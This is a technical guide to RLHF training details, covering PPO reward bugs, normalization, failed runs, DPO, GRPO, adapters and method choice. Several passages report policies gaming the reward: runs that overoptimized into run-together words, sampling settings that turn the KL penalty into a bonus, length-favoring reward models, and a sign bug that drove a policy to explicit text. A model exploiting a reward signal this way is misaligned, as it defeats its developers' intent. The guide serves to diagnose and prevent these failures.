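Using the same token for padding and end-of-text can also spoil the reward. Only the reward model's output at the end-of-text token counts as the score. For one summary that ended with "leave me alone?", the outputs at the last five tokens were −4.63, −3.93, −1.83, 0.24 and 0.65, so the reward was 0.65. The team's program located the end-of-text token by finding the first padding token and stepping back one. If the two tokens were the same, the first match would be the end-of-text token itself, and the program would step back to the question mark and return 0.24.

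The policy always generated 53 tokens, and the program discarded anything after the first end-of-text token. Summaries without that token received a fixed score of −1, so a policy that never produced it would receive −1 every time.

Giving unfinished summaries a fixed score of −1 discourages them only if finished ones usually score higher. The 6.9B reward model gave two finished summaries from the 1B supervised model scores of −3.4 and −4.0, so the policy would have scored higher by leaving them unfinished. Two examples don't show that this was a problem in training, where the 1B policy had a different reward model, but the supervised model's typical score is worth checking before choosing the fixed value. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the current guide to PPO in TRL, instead recommends subtracting a penalty from whatever score the unfinished response received, but the library leaves this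 penalty off unless the user sets it.

The format of the prompt matters too. Each prompt ended with "TL;DR:" to cue a summary. When a post was too long, the program removed whole paragraphs from the end of the post and kept the cue. It began each summary with a space and left no space at the end of the prompt, because a word with a space in front is usually a different token from the same word without one.

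### Keeping the probability ratios exact

Before the first update on a batch, every probability ratio in PPO should be exactly 1. Dropout breaks this because it zeroes different values on each run of the model, so the same weights can give the same token different probabilities. If a token's probability came out as 0.20 during generation and 0.26 during training, the ratio would be 1.3. PPO would then clip a token with a positive advantage although the policy hadn't changed. The KL penalty would become unreliable for the same reason. The team switched dropout off in PPO, and in the other two phases for consistency.

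Newer systems often generate text with one program and train with another. The two programs can compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights, which is another source of error. Interconnects' *5 useful things you'll learn in my new post-training textbook (shipping now!)* lists this mismatch among the main problems in modern reinforcement learning systems.

The sampling method must also match the probabilities used for the KL penalty. Hugging Face warns against two common generation settings: top-k sampling, which allows only the k most probable tokens, and a minimum response length, which blocks the end-of-text token until the response is long enough. Suppose the policy puts 99% of its probability on the blocked end-of-text token. The program then has to choose from tokens that share the remaining 1%. If the reference model gives the chosen token a probability of 0.5 and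 the policy gives it 0.005, the log-ratio is −4.6. With beta at 0.05, the penalty becomes a bonus of 0.23 for that token, and 20 such tokens would add 4.6 to the reward. Training may increase the reward more easily through this bonus than through better responses.

### What normalization does to training

The reproduction used three kinds of normalization. The first was the constant shift that OpenAI also applied to the scores of InstructGPT's reward model.

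The second, reward whitening, was optional. It divides the rewards in each minibatch by their standard deviation while keeping their average the same. Policies trained with whitening wrote shorter summaries and won less often. At equal lengths, their summaries did about as well as those from policies trained without it, so the lower win rate seems to come mainly from the shorter length.

The team didn't explain why whitening shortened the summaries, but the arithmetic suggests a reason. Ignoring the KL penalty, a 30-token summary with a score of 3 at the last token has an average reward per token of 0.1 and a standard deviation of about 0.54. Whitening subtracts 0.1 from each reward, divides by 0.54 and adds 0.1 back. The final reward rises to about 5.5, but each of the 29 zeros becomes about −0.09. Ten extra tokens therefore have the same effect as losing about half a point of the original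 score. This assumes that the program leaves padding out of the calculation. In Hugging Face's library, reward whitening is off by default.

Advantage whitening, the third kind, gives the advantages in each minibatch a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Kutalev and Markoff found it essential when they trained models with 7 billion and 29 billion weights for *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024). They first tried scaling the reward model's scores by a running average and standard deviation, but training often diverged suddenly. Normalizing the advantages kept training stable for much longer.

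Whitening the advantages caused trouble later in the run. Once the policy stops improving, the differences between its responses are mostly noise. If the advantages are all close to 0.01 or −0.01, whitening turns them into values near 1 or −1, so the policy keeps making full-sized updates in random directions. Kutalev and Markoff saw their models slowly get worse at this stage. They tracked scores on mathematics, programming and general knowledge tests during PPO and stopped when any of them began to fall.

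### The 1B runs that failed

Two of the four 1B runs in the reproduction went badly wrong, although they differed from the others only in their seed. Their KL divergence from the supervised model reached about 50 and 85. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The policies had learned to run words together, producing strings such as "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

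Both failed runs had a higher penalized reward than the healthy ones. At a KL of 85 and a beta of 0.05, the penalty was 4.25, so the reward model must have given this text very high scores to make up for it. PPO had maximized the reward as intended, but the policy was overoptimized. Hugging Face advises that the penalized reward should keep rising if training is working. That test helps identify a run that isn't learning at all, but both failed runs would have passed it.

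The 1B reward model's low agreement with GPT-3.5 might have been a warning, since guessing would have given 50%, but it doesn't mean that a 1B model is too small for the task. Hugging Face later ran PPO from the team's released 1B supervised and reward models, with the same learning rate and number of episodes. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the resulting policy had a preference rate of 64.7%, compared with 33.0% for the supervised model. A single run at this size could therefore have suggested either that the method works or that it doesn't.

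Ziegler and colleagues had also found that runs with the same beta but different seeds could end at very different KL divergences. Their solution was to adjust beta during training:

new beta = beta · (1 + 0.1 · e),

where e is (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2. Beta therefore changes by at most 2% at a time. If the target were 10 and the KL jumped to 50, beta would take 35 adjustments to double, so this method corrects slow drift much better than a sudden collapse.

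### A reversed sign

Ziegler and colleagues also had a failure that left the text perfectly fluent. They were training a model to continue stories in a positive tone when a change to their code reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually produce gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The effect was to train on

−score − β · KL instead of score − β · KL.

The policy still had to stay close to ordinary language, but it was now rewarded for the continuations that labelers would like least. The instructions told labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the policy soon produced only such text, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep while this happened and noticed only after training had finished.

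A chart of the KL would probably have looked normal, and the reward the program was maximizing would have gone up. Reading a few samples would have exposed the problem at once. The researchers suggested giving every labeler a way to stop the training, like the cord Toyota workers can pull to halt the assembly line. An easier precaution is to run one obviously good response and one obviously bad one through the whole reward calculation before training starts, and confirm that the good one gets the higher reward.

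### Settings in newer projects

Recent projects use very different values from the reproduction's, especially for beta.

| Source | Policy learning rate | Beta | λ | Episodes per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.05 | 0.95 | 512 |
| Hugging Face's defaults | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.05 | 0.95 | Set by the user |
| *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* | 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.05 | 0.95 | 192 |
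| *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* | 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 | 1.0 | 256 |
| *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0001 or 0 | No value function | 512 |

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) reused the reproduction's 1B models for its summarization experiments and kept the same beta, but with a learning rate almost five times as high. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) used a beta one-fiftieth as large, with an 8B Skywork reward model. It ran about 420 updates, so the policy had much less time to drift. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) trained an 8B Llama model mostly with the OpenRLHF library's default settings.

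These betas differ by a factor of 500 even excluding zero, so none is safe to copy without checking the scale of the reward model's scores. Someone starting from the released Pythia models can reasonably use 0.05 and 3 × 10⁻⁶, since those values have worked with those models.

### Finding the cause of a failure

In *Lecture 4* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert warns that the hardest bugs are silent ones, where training runs normally but the model learns the wrong thing. One example is attaching the reward to the last position in the batch instead of the last token of the response. If a summary has 30 tokens and the batch has room for 53, the reward lands on padding. A program that ignores padding then loses the reward and trains on the KL penalty alone.

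The table combines the failures above with others from Lambert's checklist and from Kutalev and Markoff's experiments.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Responses run to the length limit | Padding and end-of-text share a token | Count responses that end by themselves; confirm that the supervised loss includes the end-of-text token |
| Ratios differ from 1 before the first update on a batch | Dropout is on, or generation and training compute different probabilities | Run the same tokens through both programs without changing the weights |
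| Ratios stay at exactly 1 after several updates on a batch | The program reuses old probabilities as current ones | Recompute one response's probabilities after an update |
| Average KL stays below zero | Sampling doesn't follow the probabilities in the penalty | Remove top-k and minimum-length settings; use one temperature everywhere |
| Score and KL both stay flat | The reward is in the wrong position, or the learning rate is too low | Print the reward at every token of one short response |
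| Penalized reward and KL climb together, and the text becomes strange | Overoptimization | Read samples, use a separate judge and try another seed; then raise beta or stop earlier |
| Text is fluent but consistently bad | A reversed sign | Score a good and a bad response by hand |
| Responses keep getting longer as the score rises | The reward model favors length | Measure its accuracy separately on pairs where the better response is shorter |
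| Responses get shorter and win less often | Reward whitening | Switch it off and compare responses of equal length |
| Score levels off, then other abilities decline | Advantage whitening is amplifying noise | Go back to an earlier saved policy; stop there or lower the learning rate |
| The reward model tests well but the policy barely improves | The comparisons came from other models | Have people compare the policy's own responses and test the reward model on those |

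Kutalev and Markoff's work shows why it is worth checking the reward model. Their first one, trained on responses from a mixture of other companies' models, matched human choices on their own model's responses only 56% of the time. For a later version, they balanced the training data so that the longer response was better in half the pairs. On summaries by their own model, this version was still right 71.7% of the time when the better summary was longer, but only 33.7% when it was shorter. Anyone looking only at overall accuracy would have missed most of this. PPO made their 7B model better at some kinds of task and worse at others.

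Lambert gives rough ranges for a healthy run. The KL should rise gradually to between 2 and 5, and a value above 10 is a warning sign. PPO should clip between 5% and 30% of tokens. The KL range depends on response length, because the KL is summed over tokens. The clipping range applies only if each batch gets enough updates for the ratios to move, probably more than InstructGPT used.

When something goes wrong, Hugging Face recommends going back to an example that works and changing one thing at a time. With the released 1B models, a developer can first repeat the known result, then replace the data, the reward model and the policy separately. Most of the work is likely to be in small runs. Manning's *Appendix C. Practical Issues*, from Lambert's textbook, estimates that developing a recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the computation of the final few runs. Tülu 3 went through thousands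 of experiments and evaluations at around 7B before the final model.

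## Cheaper substitutes for each phase

The full method needs paid labelers, up to four models in memory and many trial runs. Developers have found cheaper ways to do each part, and OpenAI used a cheaper method for the first InstructGPT models it made the default for customers.

### How OpenAI trained the models it sold

For most of 2022, OpenAI's customers used InstructGPT models that had not gone through PPO. OpenAI disclosed this in late 2022 on a page called "Model index for researchers", which it has since removed but which survives in an archived copy. *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) repeats the entries for two of the models. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the index to trace the whole series.

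| Model | Built on | Training method |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | The largest GPT-3 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002, a model trained on text and code | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | An improvement on text-davinci-002 | PPO against a reward model |

FeedME, short for "Feedback Made Easy", is supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model responses that labelers rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. It needs no reward model, value function or reinforcement learning, and at 175B parameters a supervised run took about a twelfth as much computation as a PPO-ptx run. But it discards most of the feedback, because a response rated 6 is left out of training just as one rated 1 is.

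text-davinci-002 was trained with FeedME, though many people outside OpenAI assumed it was trained with RLHF. The LessWrong post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrects an earlier post that had blamed RLHF for the model's tendency to give nearly the same answer every time. Reinforcement learning may still have contributed indirectly. When a commenter asked which models had written the top-rated responses used in FeedME, OpenAI's Jan Leike answered, "A mix of previously trained models." If some of those were trained with PPO, FeedME copied their tendencies, and its low cost doesn't include the cost of training them.

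Ye and colleagues compared the models on nine kinds of language task with fixed answers. The PPO model, text-davinci-003, did about as well as text-davinci-002 on most of them. It did worse at classifying the sentiment of a text and at deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. PPO was meant to produce responses that people like, which these tests don't measure.

Developers still use methods like FeedME, such as rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which a model writes several answers, a program keeps the correct ones, and the model trains on those. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) cites studies in which this method nearly matched reinforcement learning when the answers came from the current version of the model. FeedME lacked that advantage because it used responses from earlier models.

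### AI judges in place of labelers

A language model can compare responses much more cheaply than a person can. If a judge model processes 1,000 tokens per comparison at $10 per million tokens, each comparison costs one cent, while the middle estimate for InstructGPT's labelers was 9 to 56 cents. People still have to decide what counts as better, but they can do it by writing instructions. For example, in Anthropic's constitutional AI method, a model is given a written principle and picks the response that follows it more closely.

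Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained a 13B model separately on each of 14 preference datasets and tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks. The table shows some of the results.

| Dataset | Who judged | Comparisons | Average score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | | | 56.8 | 91.8 |
| UltraFeedback, separate qualities | AI | 60,908 | 61.0 | 91.9 |
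| Nectar | AI | 180,099 | 59.2 | 93.1 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 158,530 | 58.1 | 93.1 |
| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 58.0 | 92.5 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | People | 34,269 | 51.5 | 58.1 |

The AI-judged sets did best, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and responses. AlpacaFarm allows a closer comparison because it comes in two versions. The model scored 56.9 when trained on GPT-4's preferences and 56.2 when trained on human ones, but the GPT-4 version had twice as many preferences. Some of the benchmarks also use a language model as judge, which may favor models trained on AI preferences.

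The questions judges were asked also mattered. UltraFeedback and HelpSteer had judges rate qualities such as helpfulness separately, then averaged the ratings. HelpSteer did as well as HH-RLHF with about a seventeenth as many comparisons, so a developer may save more human labor by asking better questions than by replacing human judges.

A model trained on an AI judge's choices picks up the judge's biases, including any preference for long or confident answers. Someone still needs to check a sample of those choices against the choices of the model's intended users.

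### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) replaces both the reward model and PPO with a single training run on the comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the best policy under the KL penalty. For that policy, as shown earlier, a response's score is

r(y) = β · log [π\*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β · log Z.

Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it disappears when one score is subtracted from another. If labelers preferred response w to response l, the gap between their scores is

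gap = β · log [π(w) / π_ref(w)] − β · log [π(l) / π_ref(l)].

DPO puts this gap into the reward model's loss from phase two, −log σ(gap), and trains the policy's weights to reduce that loss, so the policy contains an implicit reward model.

Suppose beta is 0.1, and training has raised the log probability of w by 2 and lowered that of l by 3. The gap is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which gives the labeler's choice a probability of 62% and a loss of 0.47. The next update raises the log probability of w and lowers that of l further, in proportion to the 38% probability given to the wrong choice. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

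DPO needs only the policy and the reference model in memory. That halves the estimated 6.3 TB for four 175B models, but it would have saved only 3% for the largest InstructGPT, because its reward model and value function were small. DPO saves more in time, because it generates no text during training, and generation takes up half or more of phase three.

The amount of computation may hardly change. With every example padded to full length, one pass over all of InstructGPT's ranked responses would require an estimated 4.4 to 9.9 petaflop/s-days for a 175B policy, compared with 9 to 11 for the PPO episodes. Using only one pair per prompt would reduce the estimate to 2.2.

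The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, so the probabilities of both can fall as long as the rejected response's falls faster. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* reports that both implicit rewards generally declined during DPO. The lost probability goes to other responses, which labelers may never have seen.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example with three possible responses. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never generates C, and in the only comparison, A is preferred to B. A policy that generates A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time has the lowest possible DPO loss, because it never generates B. The KL penalty in PPO would rule out this policy, since the reference model gives C zero probability.

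DPO's implicit reward is also less accurate than an ordinary reward model. In the N+ reproduction, Shengyi Huang and colleagues trained both on the same comparisons in the same order, and the implicit reward did worse on held-out comparisons at all three model sizes and with all four random seeds. They suspect the implicit reward is harder to learn. With their beta of 0.05, the policy must change the odds between two responses by a factor of 490 million, spread over many tokens, to make their scores differ by 1. A reward model can produce the same gap through its last layer.

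### When a separate reward model is worth training

Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as PPO on sentiment, summarization and dialogue, with models of up to 6B parameters. Later comparisons mostly favor PPO. When Ivison and colleagues used the same models and preference data for both methods, PPO averaged 0.7 points higher than DPO over five datasets. PPO scored 2.9 points higher in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. Changing the dataset could make a much larger difference than changing the algorithm.

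Xu and colleagues found wider gaps. They also tested repeated DPO, in which the model writes new responses and a reward model or a program labels them.

| Test | Supervised | DPO | Repeated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, scored by a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safe responses, 7B model | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Introductory programming problems, 34B model | 38.6% | Not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
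| Competition programming problems, 34B model | 15.2% | 0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

Repeated DPO matched PPO on safety, but its responses were much less helpful. Ordinary DPO left the model writing meaningless code on the competition problems.

PPO needed tuning to gain this lead, however. The researchers' first setup, with batches of 64, lowered the 34B model's score on introductory problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalizing the advantages, enlarging the batches and slowly updating the reference model raised it to 44.4%. A 7B model trained with the improved settings still scored slightly below its supervised starting point. A developer who can't tune PPO this carefully may therefore do better with DPO.

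A reward model helps, which is surprising because it contains no information about people's preferences beyond the comparisons it was trained on. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues studied this on summarization in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), using DPO to train every policy so that the algorithm couldn't explain the difference. They trained one set of policies directly on human comparisons. For the second set, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, used it to rank 25 new responses to each prompt, and ran DPO on the best and worst. GPT-4o more often picked the summaries from the second set. The reward model could even improve a policy already trained with DPO on the same data.

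Swamy and colleagues then tested possible explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for new responses barely helped, so the benefit didn't come simply from more training data. They think the most likely reason is that judging a summary is easier than writing one, so a reward model can learn to judge from limited data, and further training then finds a policy that scores well on it. They also found that reward models much smaller than the policy picked its best responses about as well as reward models the same size as the policy, which supports this explanation.

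In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) worked out when each method should perform better. A reward model only has to score a finished response, while in a DPO policy each token's probability has to reflect how well the rest of the response is likely to turn out. With unlimited comparisons, which method performs better depends on what each model can represent.

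| Reward model can represent true preferences | Policy can represent the best behavior | Method that does at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both equal |
| Yes | No | Reward model first |
| No | Yes | DPO |
| No | No | Depends on the case |

InstructGPT used a 6B reward model to train a 175B policy. In theory this difference in capacity could favor DPO, though in OpenAI's preliminary tests, 6B reward models led to policies as good as those from larger ones.

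A reward model has another advantage over DPO when data is limited and preferences depend on only a few features of a response. In a simplified task with two-token responses, Shi and colleagues proved that a suitable reward model's error shrinks like k · log(d)/n, where n is the number of comparisons, d the number of features and k the number that matter, while DPO's error shrinks like d/n. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, the first figure is about a third of the second, ignoring constants. In experiments with a 774M-parameter model and 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, the reward model also began to outperform DPO as the amount of data decreased.

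### Group averages in place of a value function

GRPO replaces the value function with the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt. It subtracts that average from each response's reward and usually divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group and doesn't divide.

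Suppose a model writes four answers and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0.

| Method | Advantage of the correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 1.00 | −0.33 |
| GRPO without division | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| GRPO | 1.73 | −0.58 |

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) puts the saving at roughly half of PPO's memory and computation, assuming a value function as large as the policy. The estimates above for four models of equal size give a slightly smaller saving of 44% of the memory and 40% of the arithmetic. For the largest InstructGPT, with its 6B value function, either method would have saved about 3%.

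Sampling a group of responses to each prompt also means that a batch of the same size covers fewer prompts. OpenAI's 512 episodes per iteration covered 512 prompts, but with eight responses to each prompt they would cover only 64. PPO made better use of small batches in the comparison by Wei and colleagues described earlier, so dropping the value function can require generating more text.

If every response in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the group provides no training signal. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 66% chance of failing every attempt in a group of eight. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes replacing such groups with new samples. Such groups are less common with a learned reward model, because its scores rarely tie.

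Dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving very hard and very easy questions more influence on the policy. If only one of eight answers is correct, it gets an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1.00 for each correct answer when half are correct. *BioAlchemy* (2026), which trains a model on biology questions, leaves out the division for this reason.

### Automatic checks in place of a learned reward

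For mathematics and coding tasks, a program can often score a response by comparing the answer with a known solution or running the code on test cases. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses these scores in place of a reward model, so it doesn't need the human comparisons used to train one, although someone has to supply the answers or tests.

A program can't score most of what InstructGPT's customers asked for. For example, it can count the lines in a poem but can't measure how good the poem is. Classification, extracting information and questions about a given text made up 8% of requests. Adding general questions, only some of which have a single right answer, raises this to about 20%.

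A strict check can be a poor reward even when a right answer exists. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* compares three ways of scoring answers. Rewarding only exact matches gave the worst results with all three random seeds, even when the final test also counted only exact matches. Giving partial credit for the right words worked better, probably because the policy could then learn from near misses.

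For open-ended work, developers can have a language model score responses, sometimes using a list of criteria written by an expert. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026), a project on agents that research questions online, keeps the cost down by having a fast model score everything and GPT-4.1 recheck only the uncertain cases. A model's scores are cheaper than human judgment but, unlike a test case, they can favor an answer that only sounds right.

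Reinforcement learning may also be unnecessary. In the pilot for *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model trained only on demonstrations nearly solved the benchmark. The researchers had planned to test whether a model could learn from reward alone, but changed the study to measure what GRPO adds after supervised training.

### Adapters in place of full-weight training

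Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's weights and trains small additions to them, called adapters. The adapted model replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are much smaller matrices. One of GPT-3's square weight matrices has 12,288 rows and columns, or 151 million weights. A rank-16 adapter for that matrix has 393,216 trainable weights, because B is 12,288 by 16 and A is 16 by 12,288.

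Adapters of this size throughout a 175B model would have about 340 million trainable weights. At 16 bytes each, they need 5 GB on top of the 350 GB for the frozen model, whereas training all the weights takes 2,800 GB. Switching the adapter off turns the policy back into the reference model, so there is no need to store a second copy. With separate adapters for the value function and reward model, all four models could share one set of frozen weights and fit in about 360 GB instead of 6,300 GB, not counting activations.

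Santacroce and colleagues tested adapters and weight sharing on smaller models. With adapters, PPO needed less memory than ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Adding weight sharing between models reduced the time per sample by up to 65% compared with adapters alone.

Adapters save much less computation than memory, because every token must still pass through the whole model. They also limit what the policy can learn. When Shi and colleagues froze half of the policy's layers, training a good reward model first worked better than DPO. Adapters restrict a policy differently, but a developer using small ones should at least compare DPO with a method that has a separate reward model.

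### Which phases developers still use

Of the three phases, supervised fine-tuning has lasted best. IQuest-Q1 (2026) and *Marco DeepResearch* both used it before reinforcement learning, which *Marco DeepResearch* did with GRPO and AI judges. The best-known exception is DeepSeek's R1 project (2025), which trained one version of its model by reinforcement learning alone.

The second and third phases have changed more. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, follows supervised training with DPO on preferences and then reinforcement learning with automatic checks. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, also places preference tuning between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning have thus become separate stages, whereas in InstructGPT, preferences supplied the reward for reinforcement learning.

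PPO and value functions are still in use. T1 (2026) trains a value function for terminal tasks, where responses are long and it helps to know which part went wrong. The largest commercial developers publish too little about their training to show how common each method is.

### Choosing a method

| Task | Feedback available | With a small budget | With a larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow task with a fixed format | Good demonstrations | Supervised fine-tuning alone | Add comparisons of the model's own responses |
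| General assistant | Comparisons by people or an AI judge | Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO with adapters | A reward model, then PPO or RLOO, with new comparisons between rounds |
| Any open-ended task | Ratings of single responses | Fine-tuning on the top-rated responses, as in FeedME | Collect comparisons and train a reward model |
| Specialist writing or research | Criteria written by experts | Fine-tuning on the responses an AI judge scores highest | GRPO with an AI judge, and experts checking a sample |
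| Mathematics or code | Known answers or test cases | Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers | GRPO with large batches; PPO if only small batches are affordable |
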